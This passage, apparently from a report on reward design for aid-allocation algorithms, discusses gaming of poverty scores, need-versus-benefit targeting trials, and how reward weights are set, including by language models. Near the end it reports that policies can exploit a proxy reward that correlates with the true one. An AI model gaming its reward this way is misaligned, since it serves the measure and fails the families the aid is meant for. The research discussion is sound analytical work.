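The experiment therefore suggests a smaller problem than Colombia's, but it measured only how one new question affected answers in a later survey. It could not detect lies in the targeting census itself or changes that officials made to the records. False answers like these could also distort an allocator's reward if a ministry bases it on a survey. The television question made half the country look slightly poorer for a while, even in a survey that was not used to assign benefits.

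### A rule that expects gaming

Instead of retraining after people have gamed a rule, a designer can measure in advance how easily they can fake each behaviour. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and a person would naturally do x₀ units of it. Doing more or less than that becomes increasingly costly:

cost = ½c(x − x₀)²

The person moves away from x₀ until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at

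x = x₀ + β/c

An ordinary method chooses the β that best predicts the right payment from x₀. The strategy-robust method chooses the β that works best once people have moved to x₀ + β/c, so it gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to fake. Gaming does damage because some people do it more than others; if everyone moved by the same amount, the rule could simply subtract it. The designer can also add a penalty for the burden on people, which would make the rule avoid indicators that give families a reason to give up something useful.

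Björkegren and colleagues tested the method in Nairobi with 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid them to change one behaviour, for example with 3 shillings for each text they sent. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. In later weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings if its formula classified them as, for instance, high earners. Some participants saw the formula and others did not.

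Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, estimate that calls were about fourteen times as costly to fake as texts. The ordinary rule for high earners deducted 0.499 cents for each text sent and added 0.657 cents for each call made. Given these costs, the model predicts that a typical person would send 14 fewer texts a week but make only 1.4 more calls. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the reward for calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.101 cents, which lowers the predicted drop in texts to about 3 a week.

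*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that showing people the formula reduced the performance of ordinary rules by 23% and of strategy-robust rules by 9.3%. The strategy-robust rules therefore avoided 59% of the loss from disclosure, but the standard error is 18.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

The experiment is strong evidence that people respond to a formula they can see and that a designer can partly anticipate their response. It is weaker evidence about poverty programmes, because the average payment was only about $3 a week and participants earned it by appearing rich or clever rather than poor. Phone use also explained only about 2% of the differences in their incomes, so the income rule would have been a poor way to allocate aid even if nobody had gamed it.

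Few ministries could run such an experiment for every indicator, so the researchers also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. For the income rule, using costs estimated from these answers gave about four-fifths of the predicted improvement achieved with the experimental costs, but for a rule that guessed intelligence, it gave none.

### Secrecy, costly indicators and audits

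Secrecy appears to reduce gaming by households. In Nairobi, participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the formula rewarded, although the estimates were imprecise. Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, and limited interviews before elections in some municipalities. Individuals still gamed the new system, according to a study cited by Camacho and Conover.

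A ministry that uses the MPI would find it hard to hide how it scores households, because the index's indicators, weights and poverty cutoff are public. It could keep the trained policy secret, but families could still see which neighbours receive aid. Secrecy also conflicts with people's interest in knowing why they were refused aid, and European Union law entitles them to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

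Indicators that are hard to fake help prevent households from manipulating their scores. A family can move a bicycle to a cousin's house in minutes, but it cannot easily fake a dirt floor. An official who types in the answers can invent a dirt floor as easily as delete a bicycle. A strategy-robust rule based on how hard each indicator is for households to fake would therefore have done little about the 45,000 identical records in Colombia.

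Long lists of indicators make it harder for a family to work out what to hide, as in Indonesia, but they can also make cheating by officials harder to detect. Niehaus and others, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that adding poverty indicators can worsen targeting when officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

To detect manipulation by officials, a ministry needs checks that do not depend on their records. It could send different interviewers back to a random sample of homes. It could also search the register for repeated answers and sudden gaps at the threshold, as Camacho and Conover did. But inspections may also teach people how to evade them. When Chile stepped up enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish, some vendors learned how the inspections worked and got better at evading them.

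The size of the payment also affects the incentive to lie. In Colombia, a score of 47 instead of 48 could decide whether a family received health insurance, so a small lie could bring a large benefit. A benefit that shrinks gradually as the score rises would reduce the gain from a small lie, but it would give more families a reason to tell one. Yamin's allocation rule might also discourage exaggeration, because it trims payments to households whose predicted poverty is extreme but uncertain. But Yamin designed the rule for unintentional prediction errors and did not test it on people trying to look poor.

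## Field trials that compare rewarding need with rewarding benefit

Even if every household reported honestly, a ministry would still have to decide whether to reward its allocator for reaching the most deprived households, as a proxy means test tries to do, or for the improvement that aid causes.

Suppose a program can give one $1,000 grant to either of two people. A widow who lives alone on $400 a year would use most of the grant to pay off a debt, so her yearly spending would rise by only $100. A shopkeeper who lives alone on $900 a year would buy stock, and his yearly spending would rise by $300. A policy rewarded for need would give the grant to the widow, while one rewarded for benefit would give it to the shopkeeper.

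Each reward can fail badly on its own. An allocator rewarded only for need would collect full reward for giving business training to people who are too ill to run a business. One rewarded only for benefit might never help the widow, who would gain $100 from a grant, because the shopkeeper would gain $300. A ministry can combine the two rewards by giving more weight to a poor person's gain. The widow then gets the grant if a dollar gained by her counts more than three times as much as a dollar gained by the shopkeeper. A trial can estimate the two gains, but it can't determine how much more the widow's should count.

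The two rewards also require different data. An ordinary survey shows who is poor. Measuring benefit means comparing a household's outcome after aid with the outcome it would have had without aid, which nobody observes. Randomised trials instead estimate the average benefit by comparing households randomly assigned to receive aid with those that were not.

### Cash grants in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards using a trial in Siaya County in western Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, or 75% of an average household's yearly spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. The researchers surveyed 4,749 eligible households in villages with and without grants, before the programme and again 9 to 31 months after payments were due to begin.

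The researchers used 16 facts about each household, such as its size, its livestock and whether the respondent was a widow, to predict its spending per person without a grant and how much a grant would raise its total spending. They called the half with the lowest predicted spending the most deprived, and the half with the largest predicted gains the most impacted. Each household's predictions came from a model trained on other households, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for a real pattern.

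Only 26% of the most deprived half of households were also in the most impacted half, compared with the 50% expected if need and benefit were unrelated. Without a grant, the most deprived half spent about 45% less per person than the most impacted half. But a grant raised total household spending by $247 a year in the most deprived half and by $405 in the most impacted half, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

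The gap in need is much more certain than the gap in benefit. When an algorithm, rather than the researchers, chose the household facts, the gap in gains shrank to $89, and its confidence interval included zero. The gap in assets gained was also too small to distinguish from zero.

Household size explains much of the pattern. The most deprived households had three members on average, compared with six in the most impacted households, and 36% of respondents in the most deprived households were widows. Since every household received the same grant, dividing the gains by household size reverses the ranking. The gain was roughly $83 per person in the most deprived half and $67 in the most impacted. An allocator rewarded for the average gain per person in each household it helps would therefore prefer small households, even though each grant would then achieve less in total. The choice of unit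 matters for food too. An index based on questions such as how often people skipped meals improved about equally in both halves, but total food consumption rose by $131 in the most impacted half and $73 in the most deprived.

### How much more a poor person's gain has to count

Haushofer and colleagues then asked which half of the households a planner should choose if poorer people's gains count for more. They valued a person's yearly spending *y* with the formula

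W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

When α is 0, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it. As α rises, dollars that go to poorer people count for more. The second column of the table, calculated from the formula, shows how much more an extra dollar counts for someone living on $500 a year than for someone living on $1,000.

| α | Relative value of a dollar at $500 | Share of most deprived half chosen | Share of most impacted half chosen |
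|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.3 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.6 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 43 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | about 1,800 | 96% | 29% |

An α of about 0.001 matches the choices people made between gambles in a Nairobi laboratory. At that value, the best selection includes slightly more than half of the most deprived households and about two-thirds of the most impacted. Selecting almost only the most deprived is best only if a dollar counts dozens of times as much at $500 as at $1,000, so the paper concludes that targeting need alone makes sense only for "extremely redistributive" preferences.

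That conclusion is reasonable for this programme, but the laboratory figure measures how people treat risks to their own money. The public could care more about the poorest than this figure implies, and the model allows any α for the planner. In the earlier example, the widow gets the grant once α exceeds about 0.0019.

The answer also changed before publication. A working-paper version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), reported that with α at 0.015, 64% of the chosen households would come from outside the most deprived half. In the published version, which analyses the same trial, the figure is 4%. A ministry that had built its reward on the draft would have drawn the wrong lesson about strongly redistributive preferences.

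A further problem for an allocator that makes decisions every year is that it may keep choosing the same households. Haushofer and colleagues simulated a second round of grants. With α at 0.001, 88% of the deprived households chosen in the first round were chosen again, but only 11% of those passed over received a grant. With α at 0.015, nearly all of the few deprived households passed over in the first round received one in the second.

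Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting benefit could deepen inequalities, because widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the cash. They suggest that other programmes might serve such households better. An allocator that controls the whole budget could find those programmes if its reward gives these households' gains enough weight to justify the search. The trial covers one kind of aid in one rural county, where most households own land and wealth differs fairly little within villages.

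### Lives that the money measures missed

A later study of the same grants shows that the choice of which benefits to reward matters a great deal. For *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) collected records of more than 100,000 births in the study area. They found that the grants reduced deaths before age one by 48%, or 19.5 per thousand births, among recipient households in the years when GiveDirectly was paying out.

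Walker and colleagues then divided the households using the predictions from the targeting study. Nearly all of the fall in infant deaths occurred in the poorer half. Among the households with the largest predicted gains in spending or assets, the estimated effect on infant deaths was close to zero. An allocator rewarded for those gains would therefore have steered grants away from the families where the grants prevented the most infant deaths.

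This is a real example of omission, unlike the earlier one, which used invented numbers. Infant deaths probably fell partly because mothers used the money to rest. Women in recipient households worked 24 fewer hours a week in the last three months of pregnancy and the first three months after birth, a fall of 53%. Household spending doesn't measure rest, and resting may even reduce income. Hospital births also rose by 45%, though infant deaths fell substantially even in places far from a hospital.

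The comparison between richer and poorer households is weaker evidence than the overall fall in deaths, because Walker and colleagues had not planned it in advance and it relies on the smaller group of households that took part in the detailed survey. But the differences are large enough that a reward based on spending alone would be hard to defend. Unlike spending, the MPI includes child mortality, so it would reflect at least some of the lives saved.

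In the targeting study, the timing of the cash mattered more than any of the household traits. Infant deaths fell by 39.7 per thousand births when families were receiving cash around the month of birth, but essentially not at all when the cash came before the pregnancy began. Walker and colleagues point out that checking whether a woman is pregnant may be cheaper than checking how poor she is. A ministry could use this finding by adding pregnancies to the allocator's state and child survival to its reward, without estimating any household's benefit.

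### Why individual benefits are hard to predict

In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2025) repeated the comparison with data from five other randomised trials. The trials tested grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee schools. For each trial, Sharma and Wilder compared ranking people by risk, meaning how badly they would probably fare without help, with ranking them by the predicted effect of helping them.

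In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and job training showed no such trend. Small classes were the only intervention for which targeting by predicted effect was clearly better than targeting by risk. In the other trials, the data were not good enough to show which approach was better.

This is common because comparing effects between groups takes a much larger sample than estimating an average effect. Suppose a trial is just large enough to detect the average effect of a grant. Comparing the effect in one half of the sample with that in the other doubles the margin of error, because each half has fewer people and both estimates are uncertain. Detecting a difference between the halves as large as the average effect would therefore take four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size would take sixteen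 times as many. An allocator that tries to distinguish between hundreds of household types would need far more data than that.

A poor prediction method can also make the benefits look larger than they are. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression in Kenya, the households it expected to benefit most had a predicted gain of $821 but an actual gain of $351, hardly more than the $335 gained by the households it ranked as most deprived. If the ministry used such predictions as the reward, the allocator would appear to be doing more than twice as much good as it was.

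To see what better data might achieve, Sharma and Wilder simulated a near-perfect predictor by giving it each person's actual outcome. They also deleted part of the data to bias the estimated effects, imitating records from programmes that had not randomised who got help. The table shows how many times the weight of a person at the 25th percentile of risk a person at the 75th would need before targeting by risk did better. The search stopped at 100, and a value of 1 means that targeting by risk did at least as well without any extra weight.

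| Trial | Usual predictions, 10% deleted | Near-perfect predictions, 10% deleted | Near-perfect predictions, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants in India | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Job training | over 100 | 26 | 1.6 |
| Licorice solution | 1 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Acupuncture | 4.5 | 43 | 18 |
| Small classes | 4.5 | over 100 | over 100 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that the main obstacle to targeting by effect is the lack of data rich enough to predict it, more than bias in the data or a preference for helping people at high risk. But the simulation probably overstates the advantage of such data. Someone who received job training and then happened to have a good year looks like someone the training helped, so a predictor that uses actual outcomes counts luck as well as real effects. The results with the usual predictions are also erratic. For acupuncture, the required weight jumps from 4.5 to over 100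 when the deleted share rises from 10% to 15%.

For a ministry with ordinary survey data, rewarding need is therefore often safer than rewarding benefit, even if the public cares only about benefit. The trial of grants in India is the closest of the five to the ministry's problem, and in that trial the usual predictions of benefit did no better than risk.

### Lotteries that favour people in need

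A ministry that helps only the neediest households cannot learn whether the help works, because it has no similar households to compare them with. A standard trial provides this comparison by choosing households at random, regardless of need. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2025) describes lotteries that give every household some chance of receiving help, with a higher chance for those in greater need.

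If *p* is a household's chance of receiving help, and outcomes vary equally with and without it, the number of households needed to measure the average effect is roughly proportional to the average of

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

This is smallest, at 4, when everyone has a 50% chance. It grows without limit as *p* approaches 0 or 1, which is why the ministry learns so little from strict targeting.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 households have high need, the budget covers 500 grants, and a grant to a low-need household benefits the public half as much as one to a high-need household. A lottery that gives high-need households an 80% chance and low-need households a 20% chance achieves 90% of the value of perfect targeting and needs only about 1.6 times as many households as a standard trial. Chances of 95% and 5% would achieve 97.5% of the value but need more than five times as many households.

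Wilder and Welle worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and found similar trade-offs in its data. Their lotteries could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with less than twice the sample of a standard trial. The method does not require a particular definition of need, so a ministry could use its deprivation score.

These lotteries are designed to measure a programme's average effect, which is not enough to predict each household's benefit. But the ministry can use the average to decide which programmes to expand, and Wilder and Welle argue that this decision may often matter more than fine-tuning who gets each one. The method would suit grants to thousands of households better than budgets for twenty districts, since twenty is too few for a useful comparison.

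Reinforcement-learning allocators usually experiment too, sometimes trying actions that don't look best. Wilder and Welle prefer a fixed lottery because it guarantees people in need a minimum level of service throughout and officials can run it without constantly updating a model.

### Phone calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, the Indian charity whose health calls appeared in Kim and colleagues' tests, already uses an allocator that rewards benefit. Its free mMitra programme sends women 141 recorded messages over 21 months, during pregnancy and after the birth, according to *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). A call from a health worker may bring back women who stop listening, but ARMMAN has too few workers to phone everyone at risk of dropping out.

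Its system, SAHELI, treats this as a restless multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a planner can act on only a few of many "arms" at a time, and each arm can change whether or not the planner acts on it. Here the arms are mothers. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) explains that SAHELI models each mother as a Markov decision process, and that the main difficulty is learning the probabilities that she will start or stop listening.

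Suppose Priya has stopped listening, and a call would raise her chance of listening next week from 10% to 40%. Sunita has also stopped, but a call would raise her chance only from 5% to 8%. Meera still listens, and a call would raise her chance from 90% to 95%. A planner rewarded only for next week's listening would call Priya first, then Meera, then Sunita, although Sunita is the least likely to hear any advice without a call. The Whittle index, a standard method for restless bandits, also counts later weeks. It ranks each mother by the extra reward for not calling her that would make the planner indifferent between calling and not calling.

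The reward therefore favours mothers whose behaviour a call can change, much as a reward based on gains in spending favoured larger households in Kenya. ARMMAN could add weight for women like Sunita, and researchers have used language models to write such rewards for its data. Someone still has to decide how much extra weight a hard-to-reach mother should get.

Listening is also only a proxy for health. A message adds the same reward whether a mother learns something new from it or already knows what it says. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* reports that, as of 2024, ARMMAN's scheduling programmes had always been judged by how much women listened. It cites earlier research, including a randomised trial of tailored voice calls in mMitra, as evidence that health messages by phone improve mothers' knowledge and the care of their infants. This makes listening a sensible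 proxy, but the additional listening SAHELI produces may not have the same effect, because the women it brings back may differ from those who listen without a reminder.

More recent work tests that link directly. *Beyond Listenership* (2025) concludes that the calls SAHELI selects improve maternal health behaviours. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), a review of the project's first five years, reports lasting improvements in listening and statistically significant improvements in important health behaviours from large field studies. These findings support the reward much better than listening figures alone, though statistical significance does not show how large a change is.

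Healthier behaviour is only an intermediate step towards better health. To find out whether the calls prevent deaths, ARMMAN would probably need records on the scale of the Kenyan birth census, because infant deaths are rare enough that even a large improvement is hard to detect among a few thousand mothers. Until it has such records, it could include a few health behaviours in the reward alongside listening, which would at least stop the system from treating every message heard as equally useful.

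## Studies of where the weights come from

If ARMMAN adds health behaviours to its reward, someone has to decide how many recorded messages one extra check-up is worth. The ministry likewise has to weight clinics, schools and wells against each other. Designers have taken these weights from convention, consultation, statistics, opinion surveys and past decisions, and more recently from language models.

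### Equal weights and public consultation

According to Hernández Licona, most national poverty indices give equal weight to each dimension, and to each indicator within a dimension, unless there is a clear reason to do otherwise. The global MPI follows the same rule. Equal weights are easy to explain, but an indicator's weight then depends on how the designer groups the indicators. Electricity has a weight of 1/18 because it shares its dimension with five other indicators. Adding internet access to that dimension would lower electricity's weight to 1/21, even if nobody had decided that electricity matters less. Moving drinking water from living standards to health would double its weight to 1/9.

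Governments also consult people. Hernández Licona writes that national indices reflect participatory exercises, policy priorities and agreements between stakeholders, as well as the data available in each country. Governments use this process to choose dimensions and indicators, but usually keep the weights equal. Consultation is still useful because leaving out a dimension tends to do more harm than weighting it roughly. The homelessness simulation in Barcelona, however, took its weights from local experts.

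Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, trained reinforcement-learning policies to sort complaints about buildings in New York City. Their reward is a weighted sum of speed, cost, equal treatment of richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and keeping homes in use. They present the reward design as participatory, but the consultation they describe consists of talks with tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, which helped persuade them to include the term for keeping homes in use. They describe no step in which tenants compared or chose the four weights.

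With a positive weight on equal treatment, one of the algorithms came close to parity between income groups but processed about 4–7% fewer complaints. Tenants might well accept that reduction, but policymakers would have to consult them to find out.

Complaints are a poor substitute for asking people about their priorities. Aldridge and colleagues cite earlier research that found that some New York neighbourhoods report the same problem three times as fast as others, and that richer and better-educated areas report faster. A ministry that inferred public priorities from complaints would give extra weight to people who complain readily.

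### Weights calculated from the data

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of indicators that varies most between households. Items that tend to occur together, such as a refrigerator, a television and a tiled floor, get large weights. Filmer and Pritchett used the method in 2001 to estimate household wealth in Indian states.

This is a reasonable way to tell richer households from poorer ones when nobody has measured income, but it doesn't show how much each item matters to people. An illness equally common in rich and poor families would get a weight near zero, however much suffering it caused.

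Other statistical schemes give more weight to a deprivation when fewer people have it, on the grounds that lacking what nearly everyone else has is worse. An allocator that recalculates such weights every year can lose reward for reducing a deprivation. Suppose 90% of people lack electricity and 50% lack clean water, and each indicator's weight is proportional to the share of people who are not deprived in it. The weights are then 1/6 and 5/6, and the average deprivation score is 0.567. If the ministry connects enough homes to cut the share without electricity to 70%, electricity's weight rises to 0.375 and the average score rises to 0.575, even though a fifth of the population has gained electricity and nobody is worse off.

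Dutta, Nogales and Yalonetzky (2021) call their study of weights derived from the data, *Endogenous Weights and Multidimensional Poverty*, "a cautionary tale". Fixing the weights before training removes the danger they warn about, but the ministry would still have to explain why a rare deprivation should count for more.

### How far rankings move when the weights do

Country rankings by the global MPI are fairly stable when the weights change. Researchers recalculated the index for 104 countries with three alternative sets of weights and compared each new ranking with the original. The lowest correlation was 0.98 by Spearman's measure and 0.90 by Kendall's. A Kendall correlation of 0.90 means that about 95% of country pairs kept the same order.

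Gallegos, Yalonetzky and Azpitarte, however, developed new robustness tests and found that poverty comparisons based on counting deprivations can be "highly sensitive" to weights and cutoffs, according to the Life Course Centre, an Australian research centre. Both findings can be true, because almost any weights will put two countries in the same order when one has ten times the poverty of the other, but a change in weights can easily reverse the order of two similar districts.

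An allocator's choices depend on much finer comparisons than these. In the earlier example of four people, a stove for Chitra's household lowered the MPI six times as much as one for Dawit's. Suppose the ministry raises education's weight to a half and gives health and living standards a quarter each. Chitra's deprivation score falls from 1/3 to 1/4, so she no longer counts as poor. A stove for her household would then not lower the MPI at all, while one for Dawit's would still lower it a little. A change of weights that barely affected the international ranking could therefore redirect the whole stove budget.

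### Values implied by a past programme

A government may have acted on weights it never wrote down. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, who also ran the Nairobi phone experiment, developed a way to recover such weights. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), they applied it to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households about $20 a month if their children attended school and the family went for medical check-ups.

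A programme may give a household high priority because the household would benefit a lot or because the government cares more about households of that kind. Telling these reasons apart requires estimates of the benefit as well as the priority order. Suppose a programme gives two types of household equal priority, although a grant raises consumption by 20% in one type and by 10% in the other. If consumption is all that matters, equal priority implies that the same percentage gain is worth twice as much when it goes to the second type.

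The method starts by estimating how much each household would gain. This was possible for PROGRESA because the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the rest waited until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method, to predict the programme's effect on each household's consumption, young children's sick days and school days missed. They studied 6,642 households that had both a child aged five or under and one aged 6 to 16.

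They then looked for the values that best explain the programme's own priority ranking. In their model, the value of enrolling household *i* is

μᵢ × (change in consumption + λ₁ × change in missed school days + λ₂ × change in sick days + C)

Here μᵢ is the weight on the household, which depends on the household's income and size and on the age, education and indigenous status of its head. The two λs give the value of each outcome relative to consumption. The model measures consumption in logarithms, so equal percentage gains count equally. C is the value of enrolling a household even if nothing changes for it. If the programme ranks one household above another, the first should usually have the higher total, and the estimation finds the values that make the whole observed ranking most likely.

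PROGRESA gave indigenous households 47% more priority than otherwise similar ones. But these households also gained more consumption from the programme, enough that the implied weight on them was about 12% lower. The weight on a household fell by 0.14% for each 1% of extra income and rose by 5.7% for each extra member. These estimates are reasonably precise, but those for school and health outcomes are not. A missed school day counted as a loss of 3% of a day's consumption, plus or minus about 33 percentage points. A child's sick day counted as a gain of 8%, which has the wrong sign, though the margin of error includes zero.

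Björkegren and colleagues could also start with a set of values and derive the ranking it would produce. In the table, the implied household weights stay the same and only the set of outcomes that count changes.

| What the policy values | Priority of indigenous households relative to others | Income group favoured | School days missed per child | Sick days per young child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
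| Actual PROGRESA score | 1.5 | Poorer | 0.168 | 0.637 |
| Only schooling | 0.6 | Richer | 0.140 | 0.647 |
| Only health | 1.7 | Poorer | 0.171 | 0.567 |
| Only consumption | 5.8 | Poorer | 0.165 | 0.635 |

Valuing only schooling would cut missed days by a sixth, but only by moving richer households ahead of poorer ones, which a minister who asked for "an education-focused programme" might not expect.

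### What Mexican residents said they wanted

Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 315 Mexican residents in 2021 to compare the implied values with stated ones. Respondents chose which of two households to give money to as the amounts changed step by step. The households differed in a single trait, and the point where a respondent switched from one to the other shows how much weight they gave that trait. For example, someone who finds 100 pesos for a family of six as good as 121 pesos for a family of four gives a household about 10% more weight for each extra member.

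The household weights in the survey resembled those implied by PROGRESA, and only the weight on the age of the household head clearly differed. Both sets of estimates have margins of error wide enough to hide quite large disagreements, which weakens the support this similarity provides. The respondents were also computer users on an online survey panel, who may know little about life in the villages PROGRESA served.

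The two sources do seem to differ on sickness. Respondents valued preventing a child's sick day at 34% of a day's consumption, whereas the programme's ranking implied a value of about zero or less.

### Whether to copy the implied values

A ministry could use PROGRESA's implied values as its reward. This has some merit because elected governments chose and kept the programme, the values are already on a common scale, and the ministry would not have to ask anyone to compare the value of a child's life with that of a stove.

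In practice, nobody at PROGRESA chose a value for a sick day. Officials classified households as poor or not by income, then built a score that predicted this classification from traits such as housing and occupation. The program's effects on health and schooling were still unknown, so the implied values partly reflect effects that officials did not foresee. When the government introduced a new score in 2003, the implied values changed, and the lower weight on richer households almost disappeared.

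Using the point estimates as a reward could also do direct harm, because the allocator would receive a small bonus for every day a child was ill. The method also assigns no value to outcomes the researchers leave out, and analysts using it can mistake one motive for another. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased official whose decisions appear to reflect a preference about income because the analyst left race out of the model.

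The researchers propose the method mainly as an audit. A later version of the study, *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), still aims to uncover values consistent with past decisions. In an article for the website VoxDev, the same researchers suggest using such results to bring future policies closer to people's values. This seems the better use. If officials learn that their programme gives indigenous families a lower weight, they can decide whether they meant it to. They could also check whether the health and school budgets imply the same weights, since a government that values the same family differently in each is not pursuing one consistent objective.

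### Choosing between imagined outcomes

A ministry with no past programme to study could ask people to compare possible results. Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method published in September 2026, does this without running a policy or a simulator.

In its first stage, two copies of a language model hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. They list objectives, discard any that cannot be measured with the available data, and write code to measure the rest. They also guess the lowest and highest total each objective could reach over a whole run.

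The second stage sets the weights. The program generates outcomes by drawing a total for each objective at random from its range, then presents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two objectives. Suppose someone prefers one more point of water to two more points of schooling, but prefers three more points of schooling to one of water. Water's weight must then be between two and three times that of schooling. The program keeps choosing pairs that the remaining candidate weights would rank differently, so each answer rules out some of those weights.

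The developers tested EARS in the pandemic, diabetes and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. They ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward and by the true reward, then measured how closely the two rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the pandemic results for two goals, one of which includes a political penalty for tightening restrictions when infections are low.

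| Source of the reward | Goal with political cost | Goal without political cost |
|---|---|---|
| EARS, with 2,000 noisy answers based on the true reward | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| EARS, with answers from a language model that had detailed instructions | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Code that a language model wrote from the same detailed instructions | 0.14 at most | 0.58 |

The detailed instructions were probably more exact than anything a real official would write. Under them, for example, one more percentage point of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest level of restrictions. But the code written from them ranked runs inaccurately for one of the two goals in each simulator, with correlations of 0.21 or less. For the other goals, the correlations were 0.58, 0.84 and 1.00. A ministry therefore can't assume that a clear policy document will produce a matching reward.

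The answers to the comparisons came from the true reward or a language model, not from people. The developers leave open whether people can reason sensibly about imagined outcomes. Some of these outcomes may be impossible, because the program draws each total separately. For example, it could generate a country with no restrictions, rampant infection and no one seriously ill.

The test also did not include training policies on the learned rewards. Pan and colleagues found that policies could exploit a proxy that correlated well with the true reward, so a correlation of 0.73 does not rule out reward hacking. If the language models leave water off the list in the first stage, water will not appear in any later question.

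### Rewards written by language models

In two studies, language models wrote rewards for ARMMAN's phone calls to mothers. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user types an instruction, such as to favour older mothers. Google's Gemini Pro then writes candidate rewards as code, and the system trains a policy on each. A simulation shows each age, income and education group's share of the listening under each policy. The language model uses these figures to pick the candidate that best fits the instruction, which then serves as an example for writing the next batch.

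Behari and colleagues tested 16 instructions in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. They scored each policy on a reward they had written by hand, scaled so that calling mothers at random scored 0 and a policy trained on that reward scored 1. The full search averaged 0.93, compared with 0.87 without feedback from simulations and 0.57 for the standard reward, which values all mothers equally.

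These averages hide how loosely the wording of an instruction determines the weights. For the instruction to favour older mothers, the handwritten reward weighted listening by the oldest group 21 times as heavily as listening by anyone else. In one example, the language model's final version weighted it only 1.2 times as heavily. Both are fair readings of the instruction. Another instruction asked for priority for the "technically challenged", by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or family phone. The language model's first version added women who could not read and women who preferred evening calls. After the feedback, its reward required both a husband's phone and registration through certain organisations, which is no closer to the intended meaning. Simulated results can't correct such a misunderstanding, because the model evaluates them using the same mistaken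 reading.

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, also found that when they asked this search to prioritise women with low incomes, listening fell among highly educated women, whom the instruction had not mentioned. Because income and education are correlated, a reward for one group can unintentionally take calls away from another. When asked to favour two groups, the search sometimes produced a reward that served only one, or one that did worse for both than another candidate.

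To fix this, they let the language model write the candidates but not choose among them. A separate program scores each candidate on every part of the request and combines the scores using a rule the user picks. The user can also ask to leave other groups' shares unchanged. Verma and colleagues simulated 2,100 mothers and up to 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. They used real listening records but partly invented the effects of the calls.

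| Who chooses the reward, and from what request | Gain for the favoured groups (%) | Unintended shift between other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, priorities only | 6.8 | 0.302 |
| Language model, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3 | 0.276 |
| Separate program, priorities only | 13.1 | 0.316 |
| Separate program, also told to avoid shifts | 15.4 | 0.099 |

Telling the language model to avoid side effects eliminated the benefit and barely reduced the shift. The separate program did far better on both. It avoided shifts partly because it chose rewards using the same measure of shift that the researchers used to judge them. But this also shows why a ministry will get more from measuring a side effect than from mentioning it in an instruction.

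### Disagreement, wording and the rule for combining answers

The user of that program still has to choose the rule for combining the groups' scores. Suppose three candidate rewards score (10, 1), (6, 4) and (4.5, 4.5) for two groups of mothers. Adding the scores selects the first candidate, multiplying them selects the second, and comparing only the lower scores selects the third. The rules reflect different views of fairness, so better data on the mothers would not show which one is right.

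The wording of a survey question can also change the weights. If people with no strong views divide 100 points evenly among the MPI's three dimensions, living standards get about 33, but if they divide them evenly among its ten indicators, living standards get 60. Björkegren and colleagues randomized the order of the traits and the size of the sums in their Mexican survey, which stops one version from dominating the results. Randomizing can't establish which version reveals what people really want, or whether they had a settled view before the survey.

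People also disagree, and a majority vote may not produce a usable objective. Suppose three citizens rank budgets for health, schooling and water. The first ranks them health, schooling, water; the second schooling, water, health; and the third water, health, schooling. Two of the three then prefer health to schooling, schooling to water, and water to health. No scalar reward can represent this cycle, even though each citizen's ranking is consistent.

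A method such as EARS would still return a set of weights if the ministry pooled the three citizens' answers and used the version designed for noisy data. That version treats conflicting answers as random mistakes about one shared set of weights. This is sensible for a single tired respondent, but it would count political disagreement among citizens as measurement error. Aldridge and colleagues call the setting of a public reward "an act of normative policymaking" and recommend that cities publish their weights and submit them to democratic review. The ministry would also need to publish the rule that combined people's answers, since a different rule could have produced a different budget from the same answers.
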